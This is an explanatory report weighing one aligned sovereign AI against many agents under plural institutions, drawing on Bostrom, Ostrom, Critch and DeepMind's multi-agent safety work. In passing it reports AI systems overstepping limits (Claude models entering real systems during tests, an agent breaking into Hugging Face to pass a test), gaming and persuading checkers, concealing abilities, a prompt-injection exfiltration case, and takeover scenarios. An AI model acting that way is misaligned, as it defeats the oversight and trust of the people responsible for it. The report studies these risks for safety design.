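# One aligned sovereign system or many AI agents under plural institutions

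## What is being compared, and why a group of agents needs rules

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Most work on it deals with one system at a time. But the world may eventually have many capable systems, and people who think about how to keep such a world safe fall roughly into two camps. One camp hopes to align a single system powerful enough to settle every conflict, and then let it govern. The other expects many systems with many owners, none of them in charge of the rest, and wants to align the rules, monitors and courts under which those systems deal with each other.

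If one system rules, nearly everything depends on its goals, because nobody could overrule it. If many systems share power, one of them can have bad goals without ruining everybody, as long as the rules between them hold and the others can contain it.

### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, messages or transactions. Most current agents consist of a large language model inside software that runs a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an August report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by this loop, which excludes a model that only answers a prompt. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A shopping assistant's principal is the shopper and a pricing agent's is the shop, so the two agents may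 pursue conflicting goals even if both work perfectly.

An institution is a set of rules together with the means of monitoring, enforcing and changing them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, argues that training gives a model something like norms, while an institution adds a penalty for breaking the rules, so that compliance no longer depends only on the agent's disposition. Whether a penalty can deter software is a separate question.

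The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and could control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that spread to everyone because its followers favoured one another and could police the rest. All of these could solve global coordination problems, which is Bostrom's main reason for finding a good singleton attractive. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents, as a liberal state does, and do little more than guarantee security in the background.

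The idea of a polycentric order grew out of an argument about American city government. Mid-twentieth-century reformers saw chaos in the overlapping cities, counties and special districts of big metropolitan areas, and proposed merging them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, replied that the patchwork might well work as a system. They used "polycentric" to mean "many centers of decision making that are formally independent of each other", and treated it as an empirical question whether the centres in a given place actually behave independently. They held that the centres form a system to the extent that they take each other into account when competing, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to a central mechanism to resolve conflicts. In a footnote, they conceded that rivalry and collaboration among governments can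 also do damage and "require some form of central decision-making".

So even the founding text left room for some kind of centre. Eleven years later, in *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) admitted that the article had seriously neglected the general system of rules within which the centres adjust to one another. He also gave a sharper criterion, that no single office in a polycentric system holds the ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force. This report therefore uses "polycentric" to mean several centres of authority that are partly independent, overlap, and take account of one another under some shared rules, and "fragmented" to describe a group of agents without shared rules.

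Other writers define polycentric governance differently, and the definition affects how to read the evidence. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, includes good results, such as efficiency at every scale, in the full definition. Polycentric governance can then hardly fail, because a system that failed would not count as polycentric. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026), an experiment in which 30 language-model agents can found, join and leave groups, uses a much less demanding measure. It counts a period as polycentric if at least two groups of workable size exist side by side. That is easy to measure, but it gives little information about how the groups treat each other.

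The two ideals are also closer than their names suggest. Many independent agents who all followed Bostrom's universal moral code would form a singleton by his definition, and to anyone living under it, that singleton might look much like a polycentric order with unusually good rules. In practice, the two ideals differ in whether a single authority can override all the others and answer to none of them.

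### A fishery with five agents

An example shows why a group of agents needs rules. Five AI agents, each with a different owner, fish the same waters, which hold at most 100 tonnes of fish. In each round the agents take their catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If the agents catch 50 tonnes in total, the remaining 50 tonnes grow back to 100, so each agent can take 10 tonnes every round forever.

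Suppose one agent takes 15 tonnes while the other four keep to 10. The total catch is 55, the remaining 45 doubles to 90, and the next round starts 10 tonnes short. To restore the full stock, the agents must leave 50 in the water, so they can catch only 40, or 8 each. Over the two rounds, the agent that overfished gets 23 tonnes instead of 20, each of the others gets 18, and the group's total falls by 5.

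In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) made the same calculation for herdsmen on an open pasture. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from it but bears only a fraction of the harm from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. In the fishery, if all five agents take 15 whenever they can, the result is as follows.

| Round | Stock if each takes 10 | Catch per agent | Stock if each tries for 15 | Catch per agent |
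|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first catch of 75 tonnes leaves 25, which doubles to 50. In the second round the agents try to catch 75 again, but there are only 50, so they take them all and leave nothing to breed. Each agent ends the three rounds with 25 tonnes instead of the 30 it would have caught with restraint, and it falls another 10 behind each later round.

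One agent cannot prevent this by behaving well. If it keeps to 10 while the other four take 15, the total is 70 and the stock recovers only to 60. The agents try to take 70 again in the next round, so the fishery is still empty by the third round, and the restrained agent has caught less than the others.

A quota of 10 is also not enough on its own, even if everyone sincerely agrees to it. If all five agents return to 10 after the single excess of 5 tonnes, and nobody cuts back to repair the damage, the stock falls from 100 to 90, 80, 60 and then 20, so in the fifth round there is too little for everyone to take 10. The group also needs monitoring to notice the excess and a procedure for changing the quota, so that it can decide who gives something up.

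Economists call fish in open water a common-pool resource, meaning one that is hard to fence off and that each user's take reduces for the others. A user who benefits from other people's restraint without showing any is free riding. In *Reflections on the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) described this temptation as a game between two herders. If both limit their herds, each earns 10. If neither does, each earns nothing. If only one does, that herder loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore earns more by overgrazing, whatever the other does. Ostrom then pointed out that such games assume the players cannot change the rules. This is true of the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who are in jail and have to accept the prosecutor's terms, but many people who share a pasture or a fishery can meet and change their rules.

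The problem in the fishery can arise even when no agent is malicious and each does exactly what its owner asked. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) argues more generally that training principles into one language model can improve its conduct in isolation but does not prevent the risks that emerge once many models interact. Training could help more if it taught all five agents to weigh each other's interests, but because they have five owners, someone would have to make sure that happened.

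### Three remedies

One remedy is a ruler who limits the catch to 10 and punishes any agent that exceeds it. The idea goes back to Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) argued that only a sovereign could keep self-interested people at peace. Later advocates of state control often relied on Hardin, but Hardin himself recommended something milder, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by the majority of those affected, and gave taxes and parking fines as examples.

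Another remedy, from property theory, is to divide the resource into private shares. Suppose each of the five agents has its own pen holding 20 tonnes of fish. If an agent takes 10, the remaining 10 double to 20 by the next round. If it takes 15, the remaining 5 grow to only 10, and it bears the whole loss itself. But fish in open water are hard to divide this way because they move from one area to another. Hardin thought private property was the right answer for pasture, but he saw that air and water "cannot readily be fenced", and for those he relied on laws and taxes. Some of what AI agents share, such as a budget of computing time, is easy to divide, but the stability of a market is not.

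Elinor Ostrom studied rules that users make and enforce themselves, a remedy that both of these overlook. She found that such rules worked in some places and failed in others. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishers draw lots for named fishing spots each September and then move along by one spot every day. Anyone who takes a good spot out of turn meets the fisher whose turn it is, so the fishers largely enforce the rotation themselves.

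These remedies mix in practice. Private shares need someone to uphold the titles. Alanya's fishers also had some support from the state, since national law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements and the fishers filed their list each year with the mayor and the local gendarme. How much self-made rules depend on such a background authority is one of the harder questions in the comparison. If they survive only under a state that could step in, AI agents under plural institutions would still need something to fill the state's role, and the question would then be how strong it must be.

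### Agents of different owners in 2026

AI agents with different owners are beginning to trade and negotiate, though often with a human still on one side. Pactum's software negotiates with suppliers for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, and the suppliers' negotiators are so far human. Freight companies use agents to negotiate rates with carriers, whose negotiators are also mostly human. In January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, and lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made the transaction. Machines come closest to dealing with each other routinely in pricing and bidding, where large retailers run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices.

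Reid and colleagues, who collected these cases, also consulted firms in insurance, finance and online retail. They found that few had deliberately connected agents with one another, even inside a single company, with coding the main exception. Their findings cover a selection of firms in mid-2026, and the market changes quickly.

How AI agents will come to deal with each other is partly guesswork, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a large economy of agents to arise without anyone planning it. In their example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants bid against each other, and one pays the other to give way. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early evidence that the more capable assistant in a negotiation tends to get its user the better deal, so the gains from such trade might be very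 unequal.

Some shared rules for agents already exist, mostly technical ones. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation, governs two widely used standards through its Agentic AI Foundation. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent lets agents exchange messages. These standards give agents a common way to communicate, but they do not set how much each agent may take of a shared resource, such as fish. *Governance by Design* (2026) finds a similar gap in public policy. It argues that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act broadly suit systems whose engineers assign every agent its role, and that an internet-wide society of agents, which nobody designed, poses a different problem.

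### Three settings

"Many agents" can describe quite different situations. Reid and colleagues sort them by how much common governance, at minimum, binds any two agents that meet.

In the simplest setting, one organisation governs every agent. If all five fishing agents belonged to one company, the company could cap each catch at 10, read every log and switch off any agent that went over. This would remove conflicts of interest between owners, but agents could still misread each other's messages or pass an error from one to another until it looks like a fact.

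A federation has several organisations under a common framework, which they may negotiate among themselves or accept from a mediating party such as an online marketplace. Each organisation controls only its own agents. The fishery problem applies fully here, and Reid and colleagues argue that goodwill will not solve it, because an organisation that tells its agents to spare a shared resource soon loses out to others that do not. The framework itself therefore has to ration or price the resource.

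In open environments, agents meet strangers on public infrastructure with no governing body above them. An agent can check a stranger's claims or refuse to deal with them. Rules apply only to participants who choose to adopt them, and no party has the authority to issue identities to all agents or to order a shutdown everywhere. The report calls voluntary standards in this setting "polycentric governance", a looser use of the term than Vincent Ostrom's, in which the centres had courts and police.

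None of the three settings corresponds exactly to one side of the original choice. A marketplace that writes the terms for everyone trading on it is close to a ruler on its own platform, but it is only one centre among many in the wider economy. An experiment can also mix settings. The agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* choose their own centres, but the researchers wrote the rules under which they choose, and no one does that on the open internet. A deployment can also change setting without its owner noticing. A company that builds a help desk for human customers governs every agent in it at first, but no longer does once a customer sends their own agent to ask for a refund.

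## The case for one aligned sovereign system

The five fishing agents could ask a court or a government to enforce their quota, but the most powerful actors in the world have no higher authority to ask. People who favour a single sovereign system usually start from this difference. They argue that perhaps only a power above these actors could solve some of the problems between them.

### Problems between powers that answer to no one

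Bostrom names four problems, including arms races, that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level of decision-making. Two rival states might both prefer to stop developing a weapon, but each would be worse off if it stopped alone, and neither can be sure what the other is building in secret. A treaty helps only if the states can check on each other and can punish a breach without starting the war they wanted to avoid.

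AI could make this worse. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which two countries use AI to watch each other's arsenals and both threaten total retaliation. One system malfunctions, reports an attack that never happened, and triggers a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate on their own, and in another human officers do it under standing orders. Better sensors would reduce the danger, but Critch thinks the practice of deterring threats with threats is also a cause. A singleton would not need that practice because it would have no rival to deter.

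A race to colonise space would resemble the fishery. Nobody owns the resources in space yet, so a power that takes the time to use them well, or saves some for later, loses the rest to whoever arrives first. Bostrom cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which such a race uses up much of what the settlers were racing for. Independent powers could agree to divide space between them, but they would have to enforce the agreement over enormous distances. A singleton would have trouble with distance too, but *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) suggests that it could send out only colonists with a built-in desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on, and could wait until it knew how to do this reliably.

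Another problem is extreme inequality. One state, company or person may reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) well before the rest, and use it to harm them or take what they have. Everyone might gain from a promise to share made before anybody knows who will win, but the losers could not make the winner keep it. A singleton that already existed could enforce the promise. Bostrom concedes that the winner might also become a singleton, so this is an argument for creating one early and by agreement.

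### How competition can select against human values

The remaining problem Bostrom raises is harmful evolution, the subject of his 2004 paper. He was thinking mainly of uploads, human minds copied into computers, but his reasoning applies to any agents that vary, copy themselves and compete.

He describes two ways evolution could go wrong while society keeps getting richer and more complex. In one, uploads hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because that is cheaper, until no conscious being remains to enjoy the wealth. In the other, the workers stay conscious but do only drudgery, since love, humour, games and art no longer help anyone compete.

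A simple example shows how this could happen without anyone attacking generous agents or changing their minds. Suppose these agents give a tenth of their resources to human purposes each round and invest the rest, which doubles. Their wealth grows by a factor of 1.8 per round, while the wealth of agents that give nothing doubles. If the generous agents start with 99% of all wealth, they still have 92% after 20 rounds, but only about half after 44 and less than 1% after 88.

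In this example the generous agents' share falls, but they never become poorer. Bostrom distinguishes this from extinction, but he thinks it would still be a disaster, because the other agents would use up matter and energy that could have served better purposes. He also doubts that the generous agents could protect their property forever against much richer neighbours. The rounds might also pass quickly, because digital minds can copy themselves almost at once. Their numbers could double in days, much faster than any economy could grow. Average income would then fall towards subsistence, and few agents could afford to be generous.

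The first of two remedies Bostrom considers is to stop ruthless agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent copying mistakes, but agents also change as they learn, grow and recombine their parts, and preventing all such changes might require a completely static society. Some people alive today would also gladly give up leisure to multiply faster, so the population would include ruthless agents from the start.

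The second remedy is to change the payoffs. In the example, a tax of 10% on the agents that give nothing, with the revenue going to human purposes, makes both groups grow by a factor of 1.8 per round, and the generous agents keep their 99% indefinitely. But if only one of two equally rich countries imposes the tax, its agents grow by 1.8 per round while the other country's agents double. After 44 rounds the country with the tax holds less than 1% of the world's wealth. Its government may foresee this and repeal the tax long before then. The countries now compete as the agents did, which is why Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton could give up some growth for other goals without being outgrown by an outside competitor.

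Bostrom thinks voluntary generosity is unlikely to replace the tax, because people who want humane values to survive could free ride on what others give.

Millidge (2026) argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* that even if most AI systems start out aligned, those that devote effort to helping humans may be outcompeted by those that devote everything to expansion. The systems' values may also drift as they learn from one another, and Millidge argues that almost any random drift would lead away from human interests.

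The strength of this argument depends on how much agents give up to care for humans. If generous agents give away 0.1% instead of 10%, they need about 4,600 rounds to fall to half. Patient agents could also invest everything now and be generous later, which would leave little difference between agents for selection to act on. Bostrom himself says there is no strong reason to think either that the harmful course is the default or that it is not. He adds that if agents could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, some humane ones might join the winning side of a conflict and be safe afterwards. But he regards an alliance that can enforce basic laws on all its members as a kind of singleton, reached by a wasteful and dangerous detour.

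### A catastrophe that no single agent causes

In Critch's longest story, several firms sell software that can do most of a manager's work. Companies that adopt it decide and negotiate faster, so the others have to follow or fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, and one of them also automates engineering, including work on the management software. Goods become very cheap, and most people are pleased.

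Regulators lose track because the companies stop using ordinary money and leave no paper trail. In a variant of the story, regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so the stricter countries relax theirs too. Antitrust law is little help because it depends on showing harm to consumers, and consumers are doing well. By the time people agree that the companies are working against them, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

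Critch tells the story several times, changing who automates what and when, but the outcome is the same each time. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same outcome whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to keep one person away. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the process, because competitors would take over its role.

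A sceptic could ask why AI systems that really served their owners would let the oxygen run out. Perhaps they were misaligned all along, in which case the story shows the ordinary alignment problem in many systems at once. Or perhaps each board told its system to stop asking for approval, because asking was slow and rival boards had already given it up. In that case, all the boards would have preferred a slower pace, but none could slow down alone without falling behind.

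A singleton could impose the slower pace, but Critch instead wants better alignment of each agent and research on ways for agents to interact that reward cooperation and reduce competitive pressure. His stories support a sovereign system only if nobody can build such arrangements without one.

### Aligning one system, once

More recent writers tend to assume a singleton rather than argue for one. Millidge says that most discussion of advanced AI assumed one until recently. He doubts that one system will get far ahead of the others, but he explains the reasoning. If the builder of the first self-improving AI can overtake all rivals, the task is to learn how to align that system, and then to make sure that people who know how to align it build it first. Millidge thinks the stated strategies of the leading Western AI companies largely follow this plan.

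In a plural world, every new system is another chance for something to go wrong, because alignment has to work each time, and developers vary in skill and care. LessWrong's *Singleton* notes that a friendly singleton could prevent anyone from building an unfriendly AI later. Some people add that if technology ever lets a small group destroy everybody else, even ordinary disagreements about values become too dangerous to leave to rival powers.

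### If the one system goes bad

Bostrom himself states the main objection: "All the eggs are in one basket." When a single country adopts a ruinous economic system, other countries may overtake it. Some of its people may leave, new technology still arrives from abroad, and reformers can point to its neighbours' success. In the worst cases, another state may intervene. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because no society would be outside its control, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might last forever. A good singleton could keep a variety of societies within itself as a precaution, but they could check its power only as long as it let them.

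Trying to create a singleton is also dangerous. Bostrom warns against attempting it by force while opponents still have significant power. Millidge describes a subtler danger, which is that anyone who expects the first system to rule has a strong reason to be first and to slow down for safety only as much as the race allows. The belief that one system will win can therefore encourage the kind of arms race that a singleton is supposed to end.

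The risk of autocracy depends partly on whom the system would obey. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers what happens if the first project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, grows into a world government. If a private company built the system, it would by default obey the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. Forethought thinks control by the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. It also sees a serious risk of autocracy under the governing bodies, because the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single position of ultimate power attracts ruthless people to compete for it. Some optimists reply that people tend to become kinder when they are safe, and that a ruler with nothing to fear would be safer than anyone has ever been.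 History therefore offers little evidence on whether such a ruler would be kind.

### How sure anyone could be

A sovereign system would need to be aligned before it took power, so somebody would have to judge its alignment beforehand. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would very probably pursue the wrong goals. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. Others are less pessimistic about the systems but still doubt the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

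Anthropic has tried to make the full argument for its own Claude models in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report argues that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's notice. It also lists ways this conclusion could be wrong. The models might conceal abilities, or recognise tests more often than staff believe. They might misbehave only in hard-to-find contexts, and their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

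In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show if the risk were higher. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut parts of it, but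 made no cuts.

The reason for the reassurance matters more to the singleton plan than the verdict, because a system that can settle every conflict is not too weak to do much harm. Even for existing models, that reason may not hold for long. *METR's Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)*, published in November after much deeper access to the company's data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI that speeds up AI research had been low in July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

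A system might also behave well nearly all the time and still fail disastrously. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's systems strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users want on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true now, he gives an 80% chance that it will remain true up to early superintelligence. He still thinks the rare exceptions could leave more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, although others in the same discussion disagreed. A sovereign system would make a great many important decisions. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of at least one such failure in a million decisions would be about 63%.

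Rare failures are hard to find even with full records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests they had been told were simulations. Staff found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth case emerged only after staff assembled material to share with METR. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. People outside the models held the records and could search again, but under a singleton they would need its permission to do so.

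### Whether a plural world gets second chances

Defenders of a singleton can reply that a plural world may not get another chance either. In Critch's company story, people realise what has gone wrong but can no longer shut the factories down without something like a civil war. In the story about the two arsenals, nobody has time to learn anything. Millidge thinks a major advantage of a plural world is the chance to learn from earlier systems, and points out that alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have aligned GPT-4 without seeing a system like it. But he accepts that this depends on whether the other systems can contain a bad one. If attack is much easier than defence, a single misaligned system could do immense damage or take over.

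The case for a singleton is much stronger if the dangers of a plural world stay constant or grow than if its institutions improve with experience. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to create an aligned singleton has a 30% chance of ending in permanent disaster and is safe from then on if it succeeds, while a plural world runs a 1% risk of permanent disaster every year. The plural world has the lower total risk for about 35 years, but over a century its total reaches 63%. If people learn from their mistakes and the yearly risk halves every decade, the total stays below about 14% however long the plural world lasts.

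## The case for many agents under plural institutions

A plural world becomes safer over time only if people can notice what goes wrong and fix it. Its defenders think people can, and they give several reasons why many agents with many owners would be easier to live with than one ruler. These reasons often appear together but need separate tests, because some would apply equally to a single ruler that employed many agents.

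### A forecast about where general intelligence will appear

The oldest version of the idea concerned ordinary computer programs. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler's *Markets and Computation* (1988) pointed out that computer science and human society both have to combine scattered knowledge and coordinate many separate actions, and that society has worked on this problem for far longer. Prices let people who know only their own circumstances coordinate their decisions, and the paper proposed organising large computer systems the same way.

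Three decades later, Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied a similar picture to advanced AI. He expected superhuman ability to come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a limited task. A translation service, for example, might know more chemistry and history than any person but only translate text. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything people want done. He concluded that people would have little practical reason to build a general agent that rewrites itself, but he thought somebody probably would unless others actively prevented it.

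In December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind put forward a related forecast, the patchwork AGI hypothesis, in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They argue that artificial general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, an agent that has to write a financial analysis sends one agent to find market news and company filings, another to extract the revenue and income figures, and a third to run code on the numbers. It then assembles the report.

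The argument for expecting many agents is mostly economic. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. This creates demand for specialised agents and for software that sends each task to the right one. If connecting agents becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than the safety measures for it. A better way of distributing tasks might also make the network generally intelligent quite suddenly. This might go unnoticed at first, because there would be no single new model to test.

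Part of the evidence for this forecast is out of date. The paper noted that most models could not yet complete software tasks longer than about three hours, but the best models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models become more general, fewer jobs need a patchwork of agents. The cost argument is less affected. Much also depends on the kind of work. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues support building systems from limited agents, but they cite evidence that a single agent may do better when each step depends on the last.

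In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) are much more confident and call the picture of a single, titanic mind almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, came from new ways of thinking together. They also report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 solve hard problems partly by simulating a debate between different perspectives. But a model that simulates a debate still has one developer and can have one owner, so this finding is weak evidence about how many parties will hold power.

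### What dispersed parties know and want

A second argument for a plural order is that no central system could know everything that matters to the people it governs. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues imagine a robot that offers to pay a nearby robot to do a job. The second robot knows its own schedule and how much energy the job would take. It can also pay a third agent, which tracks where other robots are, for information that helps it judge the price. The robots can reach a sensible arrangement without any of them knowing all the facts.

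This is a traditional argument against central planning, and it may be weaker for AI. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinating agent could in principle deal with every other agent directly. A central AI might therefore waste less than a human bureaucracy. Even with fast communication, owners might still exaggerate their needs to get a larger share. Prices discourage this because a party that claims to need more has to pay for it. But a singleton could use prices too. If it left most decisions to markets, it would benefit from dispersed knowledge without sharing its final authority.

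People also disagree about values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, reject the assumption that ideal reasoners would eventually converge on one ethics. They compare a diverse society to a patchwork quilt, and say that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold it together even though disagreements persist. They think AI developers should focus more on helping people with different values live together and less on finding the correct values.

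Leibo and colleagues compare a comedy-writing assistant with a technical support assistant. A mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from the first but not the second. A single system that has to serve every setting without knowing which one it is in will tend to be bland enough for the strictest. They would instead let communities shape the AI systems they use, and spread authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

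This is a good argument against imposing one set of values on everybody, but a weaker one against a singleton that tolerated variety. Leibo and colleagues fear, however, that searching for a single correct vision could itself become coercive.

### Containing a mistake

A plural system may also survive errors that would ruin a centralised one. In an essay for the Cosmos Institute, Séb Krier (2026) compares such a system to several cheap disks that together can store data more reliably than one expensive disk. Krier also co-wrote the DeepMind paper and the quilt paper, so the three are not independent sources of support.

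Dividing a task among agents can limit damage as well as provide a backup. Hyland and colleagues warn against giving one office assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication all at once, because a malicious web page could instruct the assistant to send the private data to a stranger. The attack becomes harder if one agent reads the web and another handles the data, with a narrow, monitored connection between them.

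How much this helps depends on whether the parts fail independently. Suppose four safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are unrelated, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if one in a hundred exploits a weakness that all four share, at least that many get through. Separate AI systems can share blind spots, and many agents are copies of the same model. When Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in early 2026, its users were overwhelmingly copies of one Claude model, according to elsiejang1's *Moltbook and the pluralist turn in AGI governance*.

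### Repairing the rules instead of the model

Krier argues that rules are also faster to repair than models. If a model misbehaves, its developer may need another expensive training run, and may then find that the problem appears somewhere else. In a system of many agents, an engineer can add a checker, remove a permission or audit more often, much as they would fix ordinary software.

Krier gives the example of an agent that gets the answer to a computer security test by breaking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Retraining might make the agent less inclined to cheat. A separate checker could instead inspect the record of how the agent reached its answer and reject any answer that came from outside the test. He says such a check would stop blunt forms of cheating but not every subtle one.

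Krier argues that engineers can reduce the risk of a clever agent persuading its checker to let it through by tightly restricting what the agent can communicate. An agent that can send only "yes" or "no" has little opportunity to persuade the checker. Engineers could also send each message through a randomly chosen critic, or use checkers that remember nothing between tasks. He adds that a checker can be less capable than the agent it checks, because checking work is usually easier than producing it, and each checker can look at a small part.

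Krier does not think this makes alignment unnecessary. Agents may learn to game the new rules, and human institutions often decay until they stop working. Authority is also a problem. Krier is optimistic partly because the designer of such a system can easily observe the agents, and the agents cannot leave for a competing system. A company has this kind of control over its own agents, but the owner of one fishing agent cannot change another owner's permissions. Cryptographic proofs could let the owners verify some of each other's claims without trusting each other, but changing a rule for all five would still take negotiation. So the argument from repair is strongest inside a single organisation, and a singleton made of many small agents would have the same advantage.

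### Who may regulate the most powerful systems

Legitimacy provides a more direct argument against a singleton. Evans and colleagues hold that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself". They borrow the principle from the founders of the United States, who divided government so that each part could check the others.

In their version, governments and companies have separate AI systems that audit one another. A labour department's AI might check whether a company's hiring system disadvantages some groups, while a court's AI might check the executive branch's risk assessments. They think regulators without such systems will fall behind, like financial regulators using spreadsheets to deal with collusion between AI-assisted trading platforms. They also argue that the standard method of training models with human feedback resembles a parent correcting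 a child and cannot scale to billions of agents. Human societies rely more on defined roles. A court can work whoever the judge is, as long as everyone knows what a judge may do.

Evans and colleagues sketch this arrangement in a few paragraphs and do not explain who would settle a disagreement between the department's AI and the company's AI, or what would happen if both ran on the same supplier's model. But the principle does not depend on any forecast, and it would be a reason against a singleton even if one system could do everything better than the rest.

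Checks protect people from bad rulers. A defender of the singleton could object that they would only slow down a good one, but this requires some way to know that the ruler is good. Drexler doubts that anyone could define human values in a way most people would accept, or build a system that people would trust to optimise the world for them. He adds that an attempt to take control, open or secret, might provoke other powers to strike first.

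### DeepMind's four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues offer the most detailed design for putting these ideas into practice. They want agents to trade in a controlled market, or sandbox, with monitored connections to the outside world. They combine four layers of safeguards because they expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes.

| Layer | Main measures | Dangers it addresses |
|---|---|---|
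| Market design | Controlled connections, charges for harm, verified identities, deposits, automatic halts | Collusion, chain reactions, sudden growth in collective ability |
| Baseline agent safety | Tests of alignment and resistance to attack, reliable shutdown, a separate sandbox for each agent | Unreliable or uncontrollable agents entering the market |
| Monitoring and oversight | Live tracking of risks, independent human overseers, simulated attacks, tools for tracing failures | New kinds of failure that the rules did not anticipate |
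| Regulation | Legal liability, standards, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements | Owners escaping responsibility, monopoly, safe havens for dangerous agents |

The first layer is meant to make harmful behaviour unprofitable. In the fishery, the agent that took 5 extra tonnes gained 3 tonnes over two rounds and made the others lose 8. Economists would suggest a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an action does to others. A charge worth 8 tonnes would turn the agent's gain of 3 into a loss of 5. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to a shared database. An agent pays a high fee for adding text that is 95% redundant with what is already there, because this makes searches worse for everyone. It pays little for adding new and verifiable information.

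Each agent would also have an identity traceable to a legal owner. Before a risky task, it would deposit money, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. If transactions suddenly sped up, the market could slow down a few agents or, at worst, pause all nonessential activity. The model for these slowdowns and pauses is the stock market, where automated trading probably caused the "flash crash" of 2010.

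Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with safety certificates, but admit that the costs and risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes a separation of powers for agent economies, raises the same problem and leaves it for future work.

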